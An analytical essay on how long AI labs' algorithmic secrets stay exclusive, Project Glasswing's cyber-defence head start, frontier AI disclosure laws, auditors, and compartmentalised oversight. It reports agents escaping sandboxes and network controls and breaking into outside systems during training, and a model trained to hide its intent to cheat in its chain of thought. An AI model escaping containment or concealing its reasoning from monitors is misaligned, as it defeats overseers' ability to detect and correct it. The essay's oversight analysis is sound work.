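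Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 came close to the score of OpenAI's GPT-5 sooner than its training compute would suggest. Epoch AI gives GPT-5, released in August 2025, a score of 150.0 and estimates that its training took 6.6 × 10^25 operations. Kimi K2.5 followed less than six months later with a score of 148.2 and an estimated 5.8 × 10^24 operations, about an eleventh as many. If both companies had used the same methods, and those methods had become six times as compute-efficient each year, Moonshot should have been about 16 months behind. Even at twentyfold a year, the lag should have been nearly ten months.

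Moonshot may have had more efficient methods than OpenAI, better data or help from distillation. It may also have trained its model to do well on public tests. The estimates could be wrong too, since Epoch calls its compute figure for GPT-5 speculative. But the example makes it hard to argue that a company whose model is six months behind must also be six months behind in know-how.

Distillation can close the gap between two models while the recipe stays secret, so it shortens the lag, whereas a shortage of chips lengthens it.

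The timing of releases also affects how far open models lag behind closed ones. Suppose that every new open model is three months behind the closed frontier when it is released, and that the frontier advances steadily. If open models come out every six months, the lag grows from three months to nine before the next release, and averages six. If they come out every two months, the lag averages four, even though the developers' know-how is the same. According to eWeek, Z.ai announced that it would hold back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks for safety evaluations and security work. This added two weeks to the lag for anyone waiting to download them. Closed developers can hide part of the lag by keeping their best models for internal use.

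All this makes it harder to judge Aschenbrenner's 2024 forecast that the leading laboratories would pull away unless their secrets leaked. On Epoch's index, the average lag has grown only from three months to four, and the gap in points from about 7 to 8. Over a longer period the lag has probably shrunk. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* finds that it took more than a year for an open model, Llama-3-405B, to match GPT-4. DeepSeek-R1 followed o1-preview in only about four months.

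The forecast that the gap between released models would widen has therefore been wrong so far. The small gap doesn't show that secrecy has no effect, because distillation, independent research, leaks and theft could each have kept it small. The detailed training reports from Chinese developers suggest that independent research was a large part of the reason.

### Two secrets from cryptography

Measuring how long know-how stays exclusive requires knowing when the holder discovered it and when someone else first did. Companies rarely disclose the first date. Cryptography has two well-documented cases in which the holders eventually disclosed it.

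The first is public-key cryptography. Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages had to share a secret key beforehand. In 1970 James Ellis, who worked at the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, showed that this was unnecessary in principle. A recipient could publish one key for locking messages and keep a different one for unlocking them. In 1973 his colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical way to do this using the difficulty of factoring large numbers. GCHQ kept both results secret.

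Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the general idea in the United States in 1976, and Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman found essentially Cocks's method in 1977. GCHQ therefore had the idea to itself for about six years and the practical method for about four. It did not publicly acknowledge its discovery until 1997, two decades after its advantage had ended.

The second case is differential cryptanalysis, a way of breaking ciphers. The attacker encrypts many pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way and studies the differences between the results. Differences that appear more often than chance would predict give clues to the key. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published the technique in 1990. They found that the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a cipher IBM had designed in the 1970s, resisted it surprisingly well.

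Don Coppersmith, one of the IBM designers, explained why in 1994. The team had known about the attack by 1974 and had designed the cipher to withstand it. After discussions with the US National Security Agency (NSA), which also knew of the technique, IBM kept its design reasons secret because they would have revealed a powerful attack on other ciphers. The secret stayed exclusive for at least 16 years, even though anyone could study the published cipher, including the number tables that protected it from the attack. Outsiders noticed that IBM had not explained the tables, and some suspected a hidden weakness, but they did not work out the real reason for the tables' design.

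The number of outsiders working on each problem is a more plausible explanation for the difference than better security, since GCHQ protected its discovery at least as well as IBM did. Computer networks were giving businesses and universities a reason to want secure messages between strangers, so sharing keys was becoming an obvious problem to work on. But few academics in the 1970s knew much about attacking ciphers like DES, and no outsider had a clear sign that a general method for attacking them existed.

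In a variant of Bostrom's model of discovery, n people look for an idea independently and each finds it at a rate of r per year, so the average wait for the first discovery is 1/(rn) years. With an invented rate of 1% a year, ten people would take ten years on average, and a thousand would take about five weeks.

How easily people can test their guesses probably matters too. Someone who thinks of a public-key scheme can check on paper whether it works, but researchers had to follow statistical patterns through many steps of a cipher to recognise differential cryptanalysis as a powerful attack.

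Two cases are thin evidence, and the comparison can't include secrets that nobody ever revealed. Still, the cases suggest which AI secrets might last. The reasoning model was like public-key cryptography, since many people wanted one and could test their attempts quickly. A company that knows why a promising training method fails on the largest clusters is more like IBM, because few competitors could run the experiment and the finished model may show no sign of the problem.

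## What a delay is worth

Suppose secrecy delays a dangerous capability from reaching criminals or a rival state by six months. That prevents some harm, because they can't use the capability during that time. But if society is just as vulnerable afterwards, the worst attack is only postponed. A delay lowers the long-run risk of catastrophe only if defences improve faster than attackers' access does, or if the leading developer uses the time to make its own systems safer.

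Let v(t) be the share of important systems that are still vulnerable t months after defenders learn what is coming. If the capability spreads at month T, attackers can exploit v(T) of the systems. If secrecy delays the spread by d months, they can exploit v(T + d). The delay therefore protects a share equal to v(T) − v(T + d). This is zero if nobody repairs anything, and negative if organisations install vulnerable software faster than they fix it.

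A one-month delay therefore helps a company that repairs its systems every week more than a one-year delay helps one that never does. In 2026, Anthropic gave some defenders a head start on a new hacking capability, which allows a rough estimate of how much a delay helps.

### Who got the head start

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, but withheld it from the public. Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune that the company feared the model would make large-scale AI-driven cyberattacks more likely that year. About 50 organisations had early access through Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* page lists Amazon Web Services, Apple, Cisco and CrowdStrike among them. Many other organisations depend on these companies' software.

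Withholding a finished model, as Anthropic did here, is different from guarding an algorithmic secret. But the two are connected, because the head start could last only until somebody else worked out how to build a similar model.

In June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, including providers of power, water and healthcare, sectors the first group had hardly covered (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). In the same announcement, Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools. Two months into the scheme, only the first 50 or so partners had Mythos Preview, and the new ones still had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before they could use it.

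By August Anthropic was widening access without giving customers direct use of the model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes security products that run Mythos 5, the successor model, in the background. The customer receives a particular result, such as a suggested patch, and can't ask the model to write an attack.

### What defenders found and fixed

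The partners found flaws very quickly. By May 22, they had found more than 10,000 of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's update *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found with an older Claude model two versions earlier.

Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose maintainers are often volunteers. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) recorded the company's early figures on reports and patches, and Anthropic (2026) updated them in November.

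| Open-source findings | May 22 | November 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate flaws | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched, to Anthropic's knowledge | 97 | 629 |
| Patched, as a share of those reported | 6% | 12% |

Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a candidate as any distinct crash or suspected vulnerability that Claude produced, before anyone has checked it. People have to confirm it, report it and write a patch, and by May this work was already the bottleneck. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly.

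VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by the vulnerability researcher Patrick Garrity, is much harsher about these results. It counts only 217 fixes among the 37,966 findings, and only 15 new ones since early September. But most of those findings had not yet reached a maintainer, so they could have been fixed only if somebody else had found the same flaw. The 217 also comes from Anthropic's public ledger of individual findings, while its dashboard shows 629 fixes. Garrity (2026) had noticed the same mismatch in September, in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, when the ledger showed 202 fixes and the dashboard 421. Between the two checks, the ledger gained 15 fixes and the dashboard gained 208. Claude produced nearly 12,000 new candidates over the same period, so discovery was far ahead of repair on either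 count. Some of the backlog was also out of date, since Garrity had found 18 flaws in September that were already patched when Anthropic reported them.

Many of the findings were also less serious than they first appeared. Garrity found that, among flaws rated by both Claude and a maintainer, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that way. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reports that Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, reviewed 34 reports from Anthropic, found that 19 weren't vulnerabilities, and confirmed six as low severity. Volunteers who have to dismiss false alarms lose some of the time that the delay was supposed to give them.

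In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier objects that Anthropic withholds the details and expects people to trust its totals. Anthropic's reason is that describing a flaw before users have installed the patch would help attackers. Withholding details until then is standard practice in the software industry, but it means outsiders can't yet check most of the work.

Companies repairing their own code were much faster. Anthropic's May update reports that business customers used Claude Opus 4.7, a model already on general sale, to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. The update doesn't give their severities, so they may have been easier to fix. But the comparison suggests that having the staff and authority to change the code matters at least as much as having the best model.

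### From a patch to a protected user

Anthropic reports that maintainers took two weeks on average to patch a serious flaw found by Mythos Preview. People using the software then have to install the patch. Infosecurity Magazine's *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody’s Finds* gives the best available estimate of how long that takes. The median time for organisations to patch was 87 days for flaws that attackers were known to be exploiting and 107 days for others. Moody's used data from February 2026, before Mythos Preview, so these times may have changed.

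Together, the two steps take roughly three and a half to four months to make half the affected systems safe. This is a crude sum of an average and a median from different sets of flaws, and it leaves out the wait before someone checks a finding.

Attackers can be much quicker. The security company Rapid7 tracked 43 serious flaws that attackers began exploiting in the third quarter of 2026, and Help Net Security's *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure* (2026) reports an average of three days between public disclosure and exploitation. Attackers can use a patch to find the flaw it fixes, so announcing thousands of patches could make organisations that are slow to install them less safe for a while.

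There was little sign of that by the autumn. VulnCheck had linked 442 published vulnerabilities to Anthropic's work and knew of only two that attackers had exploited. Rapid7 found that AI played an operational part in 8% of the threat reports it followed. These figures could mean that defenders fixed the worst flaws in time, or that attackers had enough older flaws to use and didn't need new ones.

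Organisations also differ greatly in how much they can do with a few months. Help Net Security's *Most open critical and high flaws are over 90 days old* (2026) reports data from Detectify, a company that scans its customers' internet-facing systems. The first column of figures below shows the share of serious flaws that each sector fixed within 90 days. The other two are estimates that assume each sector keeps fixing the same share of its remaining flaws every 90 days. The share fixed after t days is then 1 − (1 − s)^(t/90), where s is the share fixed in the first 90.

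| Sector | Fixed in 90 days | Fixed in 4 months, at the same pace | Fixed in a year, at the same pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer goods | 46.2% | 56% | 92% |
| Technology | 37.4% | 46% | 85% |
| Finance | 30.6% | 39% | 77% |
| Manufacturing | 23.9% | 31% | 67% |
| Public bodies | 8.3% | 11% | 30% |

The extended figures are probably too optimistic, since organisations tend to fix the easy flaws first. Even on those figures, a public body would have 70% of its serious flaws left after a year's delay. Detectify's chief executive blames old equipment, slow procurement, divided ownership and systems that can't go offline. More time doesn't remove any of these obstacles unless somebody provides money and staff, or makes one department responsible.

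### How long the head start lasted

Anthropic lost its exclusive position within weeks. In May, The Decoder's *Anthropic warns Claude Mythos Preview finds bugs faster than developers can patch* noted that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was already publicly available and was close to Mythos Preview on most of the exploit benchmarks Anthropic had cited. AISI found a somewhat larger difference on its simulated corporate network, where a newer version of Mythos Preview completed the attack in six of ten attempts and GPT-5.5 in three of ten. With so few attempts, the difference could be due to chance. The network was undefended, and the models started with a foothold inside it.

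GPT-5.5 is a closed model, so OpenAI can still refuse requests and ban customers. Attackers gain much more from a model they can download. If only downloadable models count, the head start lasted about five months, until GLM-5.3 showed strong abilities of the same kind. In June, Anthropic had expected many other companies to have such models within 6 to 12 months, and at least one was quicker.

Five months is slightly longer than a typical repair, which takes three and a half to four months. A software company that joined in April and fixed its worst flaws promptly could therefore have protected perhaps half its users in time. A water company that joined in June had at most three months, and the maintainer of a small open-source library who first heard from Anthropic in October had none.

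The table of sectors also gives a rough value for extra secrecy. If better protection of training methods had delayed GLM-5.3 by one more month, from five months to six, then at Detectify's rates technology companies would have fixed about seven percentage points more of their serious flaws, and public bodies two to three points more. That is a real benefit if an attack on one of those systems would be disastrous, but a hospital might gain more from hiring someone to install the patches it already has.

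Some people argue that defenders who always have the newest model can hold off anyone using an older one. Toner thinks this can partly work in some cases. Glasswing suggests that it isn't enough by itself, because a better model speeds up finding flaws far more than fixing them.

### Biology takes longer

Biological defences depend on laboratories, factories and international supply chains, and most take longer to build than a software patch takes to install. The table compares one example of each main defence with the software figure.

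| Defence | Example | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Software repair | From reporting a serious flaw to half of systems patched | 3.5 to 4 months |
| Vaccines | From publication of the Covid-19 virus's genome to the first authorisation of a fully tested vaccine, in Britain | 326 days |
| Detection | From the launch of the American wastewater monitoring system in September 2020 to its first national data on the public Covid tracker | 17 months |
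| Screening of DNA orders | From the White House's 2024 framework to its deadline for sellers to check sequences as short as 50 DNA letters | 2.5 years |

The vaccine figure is the one used by the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), an international body that funds vaccine development and wants to cut the time to 100 days. It covers only the time to authorisation, and most of the world's population waited much longer for a dose. The wastewater system, run by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, tested for one virus that scientists had already identified, whereas an engineered pathogen might be new. The date in the screening framework was only a target, and in May 2025, well before that date, an executive order told officials to revise or replace the framework.

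A delay of four months would not have been long enough for any of the three biological defences. Nobody can even start developing a vaccine until they know the pathogen. A software company can use a powerful model to find flaws in its products before an attacker does, but health officials can't vaccinate people against a virus that a terrorist hasn't designed yet. They can, however, build general capacity in advance. Toner's list of preparations includes factories and other infrastructure that can quickly increase production of whichever vaccine is needed.

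Attackers also need more time in biology. Kapoor and Narayanan, in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, want governments to track access to dangerous materials. They also want governments to have trusted experts try to make dangerous compounds with AI's help, which would expose gaps in the controls. Each such obstacle adds to whatever delay secrecy provides.

In biology, a delay of a few months helps mainly if long programmes are already under way and close to finishing. Delaying outsiders by the full 2.5 years in the screening example would be very difficult with a single secret. By the delay formula used earlier for efficiency gains, if outsiders' methods improve sixfold a year, the secret would have to cut training compute by a factor of 6^2.5, or about 88. That exceeds the 61-fold difference between developers, which is the upper limit used for a secret's saving. If outsiders'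 methods improve threefold a year, a 16-fold saving would be enough, provided nobody leaked or rediscovered the secret.

### What developers did with their own time

The condition also requires the leader to spend the time on safety. Aschenbrenner expected a comfortable lead to allow an extra six months of alignment research. In 2026 the leading companies did pause some of their work, but for much less than six months and without a comfortable lead over their rivals.

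In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test. OpenAI later stopped part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks and, according to its September post *Path to Astra*, delayed its largest planned run until August 28. It began releasing GPT-6 Astra on September 3. Later that month another agent got past the company's network controls during training, and OpenAI said it would pause other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models until it had better safeguards. By December, AISI had tested GPT-6.2 Astra.

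Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests. On August 31 it said it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks.

These pauses show that a company will give up weeks of work after an alarming incident, even without a long lead. They are weaker evidence for Aschenbrenner's claim. Both companies were mainly trying to keep agents contained during training and tests, an urgent problem but a much narrower one than learning to make a more capable system do what people intend. Nobody has shown that either company would have stopped longer if it had been further ahead.

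Glasswing offers a better test, because Anthropic had chosen to hold back a valuable product. In May, the company said that no developer, itself included, had safeguards strong enough for a public release of such a model. By August, it had made Claude Fable 5 broadly available with safeguards that blocked cyber work useful to both attackers and defenders. Anthropic therefore spent some of the time on safety, but it also built Mythos 5, and in November it released Mythos 5.2. *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that, according to Anthropic, the new model was better at finding vulnerabilities and less inclined to escape from test environments. Anthropic had improved both safety and capability while maintainers were still working through flaws that the earlier models had found.

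Dario Amodei wanted a much longer delay. In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he called for a slowdown that could gain "an extra year or two". He proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of development across the industry, and seeking international cooperation. Anthropic unilaterally committed to the first step, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match it. Evaluators can do useful work without slowing a company much, but the extra year or two depends on the other two steps, which no company can take alone.

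A delay of a year or two would matter far more than the few months Glasswing provided. It is long enough to develop a vaccine or set up a monitoring system, and at Detectify's rates it would let most companies fix most of their known flaws.

### How a lead disappears

Leaks could easily use up that much time. At sixfold annual progress, a method that cuts training compute tenfold is worth about 1.3 years, so a rival outside the agreement could gain most of the time the slowdown was supposed to provide by obtaining one.

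A leak is most dangerous when the leading company has paused development. Suppose a company is 12 months ahead and plans to pause for six months to do safety work. If a leak gives its closest rival eight months' worth of progress, only four months of the lead remain, and the company will fall behind before it finishes. It may then shorten the pause or abandon it. Anyone who wants developers to slow down therefore has good reason to want their methods guarded, even if those methods have nothing to do with weapons. Defenders have a similar interest, since a leak to an open-weight developer would shorten their head start.

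But guarding a lead may also make rivals work faster. A government that can't see what a foreign laboratory has achieved may assume the worst, spend more and skip tests to catch up. In the earlier example, security slowed the leader to 90% of its normal pace while a rival worked at 50% of that normal pace, so the gap grew at 40%. If fear of the leader's secrets raises the rival's pace to 70%, the gap grows at only 20%, and the leader needs twice as long to build the same lead. Hendrycks and colleagues fear a worse response, that a rival would sabotage the project before it could succeed.

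A company that keeps a better training method secret is also not obliged to use its lead well. It will want to train with the method, and each month of caution costs it revenue that a competitor might take. A promise made in advance would help, especially one that tied release to the state of the defences. For Glasswing, Anthropic instead said it would release Mythos-class models generally once the models themselves had strong enough safeguards. It did not make release depend on how many of the flaws the models had found were fixed.

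## Whether overseers can see what rivals cannot

A company can misuse a secret lead unless somebody outside it knows enough to object. Regulators, auditors and independent evaluators might be able to learn what competitors and thieves can't. Three American states and the European Union have passed laws on what the largest AI developers must disclose, but only the European law directly requires a company to document how it trained its model.

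### Four laws compared

The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), usually called SB 53, was the first of three state laws on frontier AI. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, known as SB 315, follow it closely. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes all three as using the same regulatory template. Most of their duties apply to companies that have over $500 million in annual revenue and train models with more than 10^26 operations.

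Each of these companies must publish a framework that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. These are risks that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. When a company releases a new model, it must also publish a report that summarises its risk assessments and says how far outside evaluators were involved. The report must list the languages the model supports but need not describe how the model was trained.

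| Law or code | What it requires about methods | Who receives it | What protects secrets |
|---|---|---|---|
| California Legislature, SB 53 | Nothing about training; only how the company manages risk | The public, plus confidential summaries for the state | The company may redact trade secrets if it justifies doing so |
| New York State Legislature, RAISE Act | The same, though the regulator may consider further requirements | The public, plus confidential summaries for a new state office | The same redaction rule |
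| Illinois General Assembly, SB 315 | The same, plus whatever an auditor reasonably needs | The public, the state and a private auditor | The same redaction rule, except that the auditor sees full documents under security restrictions |
| European Union, AI Act | Training methods, main design choices and the reasons for them | The EU's AI Office, on request | Officials have a legal duty of confidentiality |
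| European Commission, code of practice | Access to a model's internal workings and reasoning | Qualified outside evaluators | Evaluators must follow security and confidentiality rules |

The state frameworks must also cover cybersecurity, but only for unreleased model weights. A company could therefore describe how it protects its weights without saying who can read its training recipes.

### Redactions and confidential summaries

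All three states let a company redact whatever it must to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The company has to describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the unredacted text for five years. Neither California nor New York gives officials a routine right to read the unredacted text.

A company that redacts too much risks only a small fine. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, and New York's can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Amodei described many algorithmic secrets as worth $100 million, so a $1 million fine would be 1% of the value of one such secret. Harm to the company's reputation might deter it more than the fine.

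California and New York require large developers to send state officials summaries that rivals can't read. These cover any assessment a developer has made of catastrophic risk from using its own models internally, and they are due every three months or on another reasonable schedule. California lets the company specify that other schedule, while New York's regulator has to agree to it. The summaries are exempt from public-records requests, and officials must limit who sees them. The requirement partly closes the gap in oversight of internal models that Clymer and colleagues noticed in 2025.

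However, the company writes the summary itself, and only if it has made an assessment. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 essay on protecting internal models, warns that companies may never evaluate some of them. A company might remove the safeguards from a released model for use in safety research and never test the new version separately. The essay recommends that companies keep an inventory of all such models and check whether each one needs full testing. Without an inventory, a regulator could receive an accurate summary every quarter and still not know about the company's most dangerous model.

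SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal body. A secret federal project might therefore escape California's scrutiny, even though exclusive access by a few officials is one of the main dangers in the argument about concentrated power.

### The Illinois auditor

Illinois goes further by requiring an annual independent audit, which *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes as the first such requirement in any state. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that New York's final act left out both audits and whistleblower protections. The Illinois audits begin in 2028, which MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* says leaves about a year and a half to build the necessary expertise.

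The auditor can see everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of published documents. In return, the company can make the auditor read the material on its premises and restrict note-taking and copying. These restrictions protect large secrets much better than small ones, since an auditor will probably remember a one-sentence trick. They can also weaken the audit, because an auditor who can only read the code for a reward check may miss a fault that running it would reveal. A company could solve this by letting the auditor run the code on a secure computer on site.

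The auditor's access is broader than its task, which is to check whether the company has complied with the law's disclosure and risk-management requirements, including its own framework. The auditor doesn't have to decide whether a model is safe. If the framework has no rule about rewarding or penalizing a model's reasoning during training, the auditor could find the company compliant without looking at the rewards.

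The company chooses and pays the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a redacted copy and send the same copy to the state. A private auditor may therefore know more than the government. The Illinois General Assembly seems to have expected officials to obtain a full report occasionally, since the act exempts any unredacted copy they hold from public-records requests.

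### What European officials can ask for

Annex XI of the European Union's AI Act (2024) requires developers to document their training methods and techniques, their main design choices, the reasons and assumptions behind those choices, and what the model is "designed to optimise for". This is much closer to the contents of an algorithmic secret than anything in the American laws. A company sends the documentation to the AI Office only on request, so an official has to know enough to ask. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the European Commission could enforce the rules from August 2, 2026, including by requesting information and access to models.

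The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is a voluntary way to comply with the EU's AI Act. As Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) summarises the code, outside evaluators should get adequate access to the model, which can include its chains of thought, its activations (the numbers that pass through the network as it works), and the version with the fewest safety measures. A company can skip outside evaluation if its model is comparably safe to one already proven safe, or if it can't find suitable evaluators after a reasonable effort.

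The European rules therefore divide the evidence between two groups. Evaluators can study the finished model closely but may not see how the company trained it, while officials can read about the training but may lack the skill or equipment to test the model. If an evaluator found a model's reasoning suspiciously bland, someone would have to compare that finding with the training documents. An AI Office team with access to both could do this if the company had described its methods accurately and in detail.

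### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to embed outside evaluators, who could combine both kinds of evidence. An evaluator working inside a company could test a model during training, ask the engineers about an odd result and then look at the rewards that might have caused it. An annual auditor would arrive too late to do most of this.

The pledges don't show that anyone is working this way yet. To show it has kept its promise, a company would have to name its evaluators and say which models, training records and meetings they can see. It would also have to let them report a danger to the government without asking permission. An evaluator who can see everything but needs the company's approval to report it helps the company's managers but does little to protect the public. Because the commitment is voluntary, the company could also narrow the access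 later, perhaps just as its methods became most sensitive.

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face shows why the type of access matters. METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety research organisations, examined the incident from outside OpenAI. In such cases, the agents' commands, messages and written reasoning can help investigators work out what the agents did and what they seemed to want. To find out why training had produced agents that would act this way, investigators would also need the practice tasks and reward checks, which companies guard closely. They would also need a way to confirm that the company had handed over all the relevant records.

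Every outsider with access is another person who could leak. *Closing the AI Security Gap* describes a reported breach in April 2026, on the day Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, in which unauthorised users reached the company's Mythos Preview model through a contractor's access. The other lapses the essay lists did not come from outside reviewers. A hacker got into OpenAI's internal messages in 2023, and Anthropic accidentally exposed material twice in March 2026, including the source code of its Claude Code application.

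The added risk from a few evaluators may be fairly small. Suppose that 50 employees know a method, that three evaluators learn it too, and that each person is equally likely to leak it. The expected number of leaks rises by 6%. If only five employees knew the method, three evaluators would raise it by 60%, so outside access adds proportionally more risk for a company's most closely held secrets. Evaluators also change jobs, and some may visit several competing companies. Requiring evaluators to wait before joining a competitor would help, though it would make them harder to recruit.

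### What outsiders need to know about training

Evaluators can answer many safety questions without seeing a model's full training recipe. One of the most important is whether training rewarded or penalised the model for what it wrote in its chain of thought. Developers monitor the chain of thought for signs that a model plans to cheat or deceive, but this works only if the text reflects the model's actual reasoning fairly accurately.

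In an experiment published in March 2025, OpenAI researchers penalised a model when its reasoning revealed that it was trying to cheat on programming tasks. With enough of this training, the model still cheated often but stopped revealing its intention. An outsider who saw only the reasoning would have found this model more reassuring than one that admitted to cheating.

A company can often disclose whether training rewards acted on a model's reasoning without giving away much else. When OpenAI introduced o1, it explained that it couldn't train the model's chain of thought to comply with its policies if it wanted to use that reasoning for monitoring. Competitors learned almost nothing from this about how to train a reasoning model. DeepSeek disclosed that it rewarded R1 for keeping its reasoning in one language. That reward seems much less likely to teach concealment than a penalty for admitting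 to cheating, so an evaluator needs to know whether any rewards acted on the reasoning, which ones did, and what they encouraged.

Engineers can give a truthful answer that is wrong because they haven't noticed a programming error. For example, an error might pass a model's reasoning to a grader that was supposed to see only the final answer. To detect this, somebody has to inspect the code or the records of what the grader received. The table suggests how much different disclosures would give away.

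| Information about training | What an overseer could judge with it | What a rival would gain |
|---|---|---|
| Which rewards acted on the written reasoning | How far to trust the reasoning as evidence | Very little |
| Whether practice tasks included cyberattacks | Which skills need harder testing | Little, unless the tasks leak too |
| How much compute a new method saves | How capable the next model might be | Proof that such a saving is possible |
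| Full reward code and practice tasks | Whether the training has hidden faults | A large part of the recipe |

A company could publish the first item and give the next two to regulators in confidence. The last needs on-site inspection, preferably by people who can run the code as well as read it. This seems better than the state laws' redaction rule, which lets a company cite trade secrecy to withhold anything from a one-word answer to a hundred thousand lines of code.

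### What compartments do to internal oversight

Employees are usually the first who could notice a problem, but strict security limits what they know. Clymer and colleagues want developers to thoroughly understand the safety-critical details of how they train and test their models, and to keep their critical software secure. These aims conflict if a developer protects its software by dividing knowledge among so many people that nobody understands the whole system.

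A simple model shows the trade-off. Suppose a training system has k parts and each employee can see m of them. One dishonest employee can then reveal m/k of the system. But some dangers arise only from the combination of two parts, such as a tool that lets the model read files and a reward check stored in one of those files. If the company assigns access at random, the probability that an employee can see both parts of a particular pair is

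m(m − 1) / (k(k − 1))

The table applies this to an invented company with ten parts and 200 employees. It assumes that anyone who can see both parts has a 10% chance of noticing the danger and reporting it, independently of everyone else.

| Parts each employee can see | Share one leaker could reveal | Employees who can see both parts | Chance that at least one reports the danger |
|---|---|---|---|
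| 10 | 100% | 200 | Nearly 100% |
| 5 | 50% | About 44 | 99% |
| 2 | 20% | About 4 | 34% |
| 1 | 10% | 0 | 0% |

In this example, moderate restrictions halve what a leaker could take and barely change the chance of a warning. Going from five parts to two reduces that chance far more, because so few people are left who could notice the problem. Real employees don't act independently, since they talk to one another and may all fear the same manager, so the actual chances could be quite different.

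The company could give a small safety team access to every part. If ten reviewers joined the four employees who could already see both parts, the chance of a warning would rise from 34% to 77% under the same assumptions. Each reviewer could also leak the entire system, so the company would need to vet and monitor all ten. The added risk seems worthwhile for a company that has reached the stricter insight security levels, because its protections against theft would otherwise hide the system from its own safety staff. Embedded evaluators could join the same team.

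Employees who notice a danger also need a safe way to report it. SB 53 forbids a developer from punishing a "covered employee" who tells the attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and share reports every quarter with all directors except those accused of wrongdoing in them. But the term covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer who builds reward checks might not qualify. General California law would still protect that engineer for reporting a legal violation, but a dangerous training method may not break any law.

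Clymer and colleagues suggest that governments could also interview or survey a company's technical staff to find problems that official summaries leave out, provided the staff know enough to answer. Oversight gets harder as AI agents take over more of the work. Clymer and colleagues set one threshold at the point where losing its agents would hurt a company's research more than laying off half its software engineers and researchers. They warn that agents could falsify safety experiments or plant faults in code before or soon after that point, so companies need people who understand the results well enough to catch this.

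Security staff and researchers might accept compartments more readily if they helped design them. *Closing the AI Security Gap* recommends surveying employees about how stricter rules would affect their work. A company could use the same survey to ask employees what they can no longer check.

### Whether to share alignment methods

Some safety know-how would do more good if competitors had it too. If one company discovers how to stop agents from escaping their test environments and keeps the method secret, everyone else remains exposed to other companies' agents. Bostrom's view that openness about safety techniques is clearly good seems right for a method like this, which helps contain a model without making it more capable.

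Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a harder case. Researchers concerned with AI safety helped develop it as a way to teach goals that are difficult to write down. People compare pairs of answers, and the developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict their choices. If the reward model gives two answers scores of r_a and r_b, the predicted probability that people will prefer the first is

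P = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_a − r_b)))

Equal scores give 50%, while a lead of two points gives about 88%. The developer then trains the language model with reinforcement learning to write answers that score highly.

In 2022 OpenAI published results for language models trained with RLHF. People preferred the answers of a model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, with 175 billion. The trained models were also more truthful and produced less toxic text. RLHF soon became part of how developers build commercial chatbots, so publishing it gave competitors a valuable product technique as well as a safety method.

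A safety method that also improves the product spreads most easily, but sharing it also does the most to speed up rivals. RLHF, for example, makes a model better at following instructions, including harmful ones if the developer rewards that. Someone worried about a race could reasonably conclude that OpenAI should have kept it secret. But companies with little interest in safety adopted RLHF because it was useful. If it had made models safer but slower or less helpful, many competitors would have ignored it even if OpenAI had published every detail.

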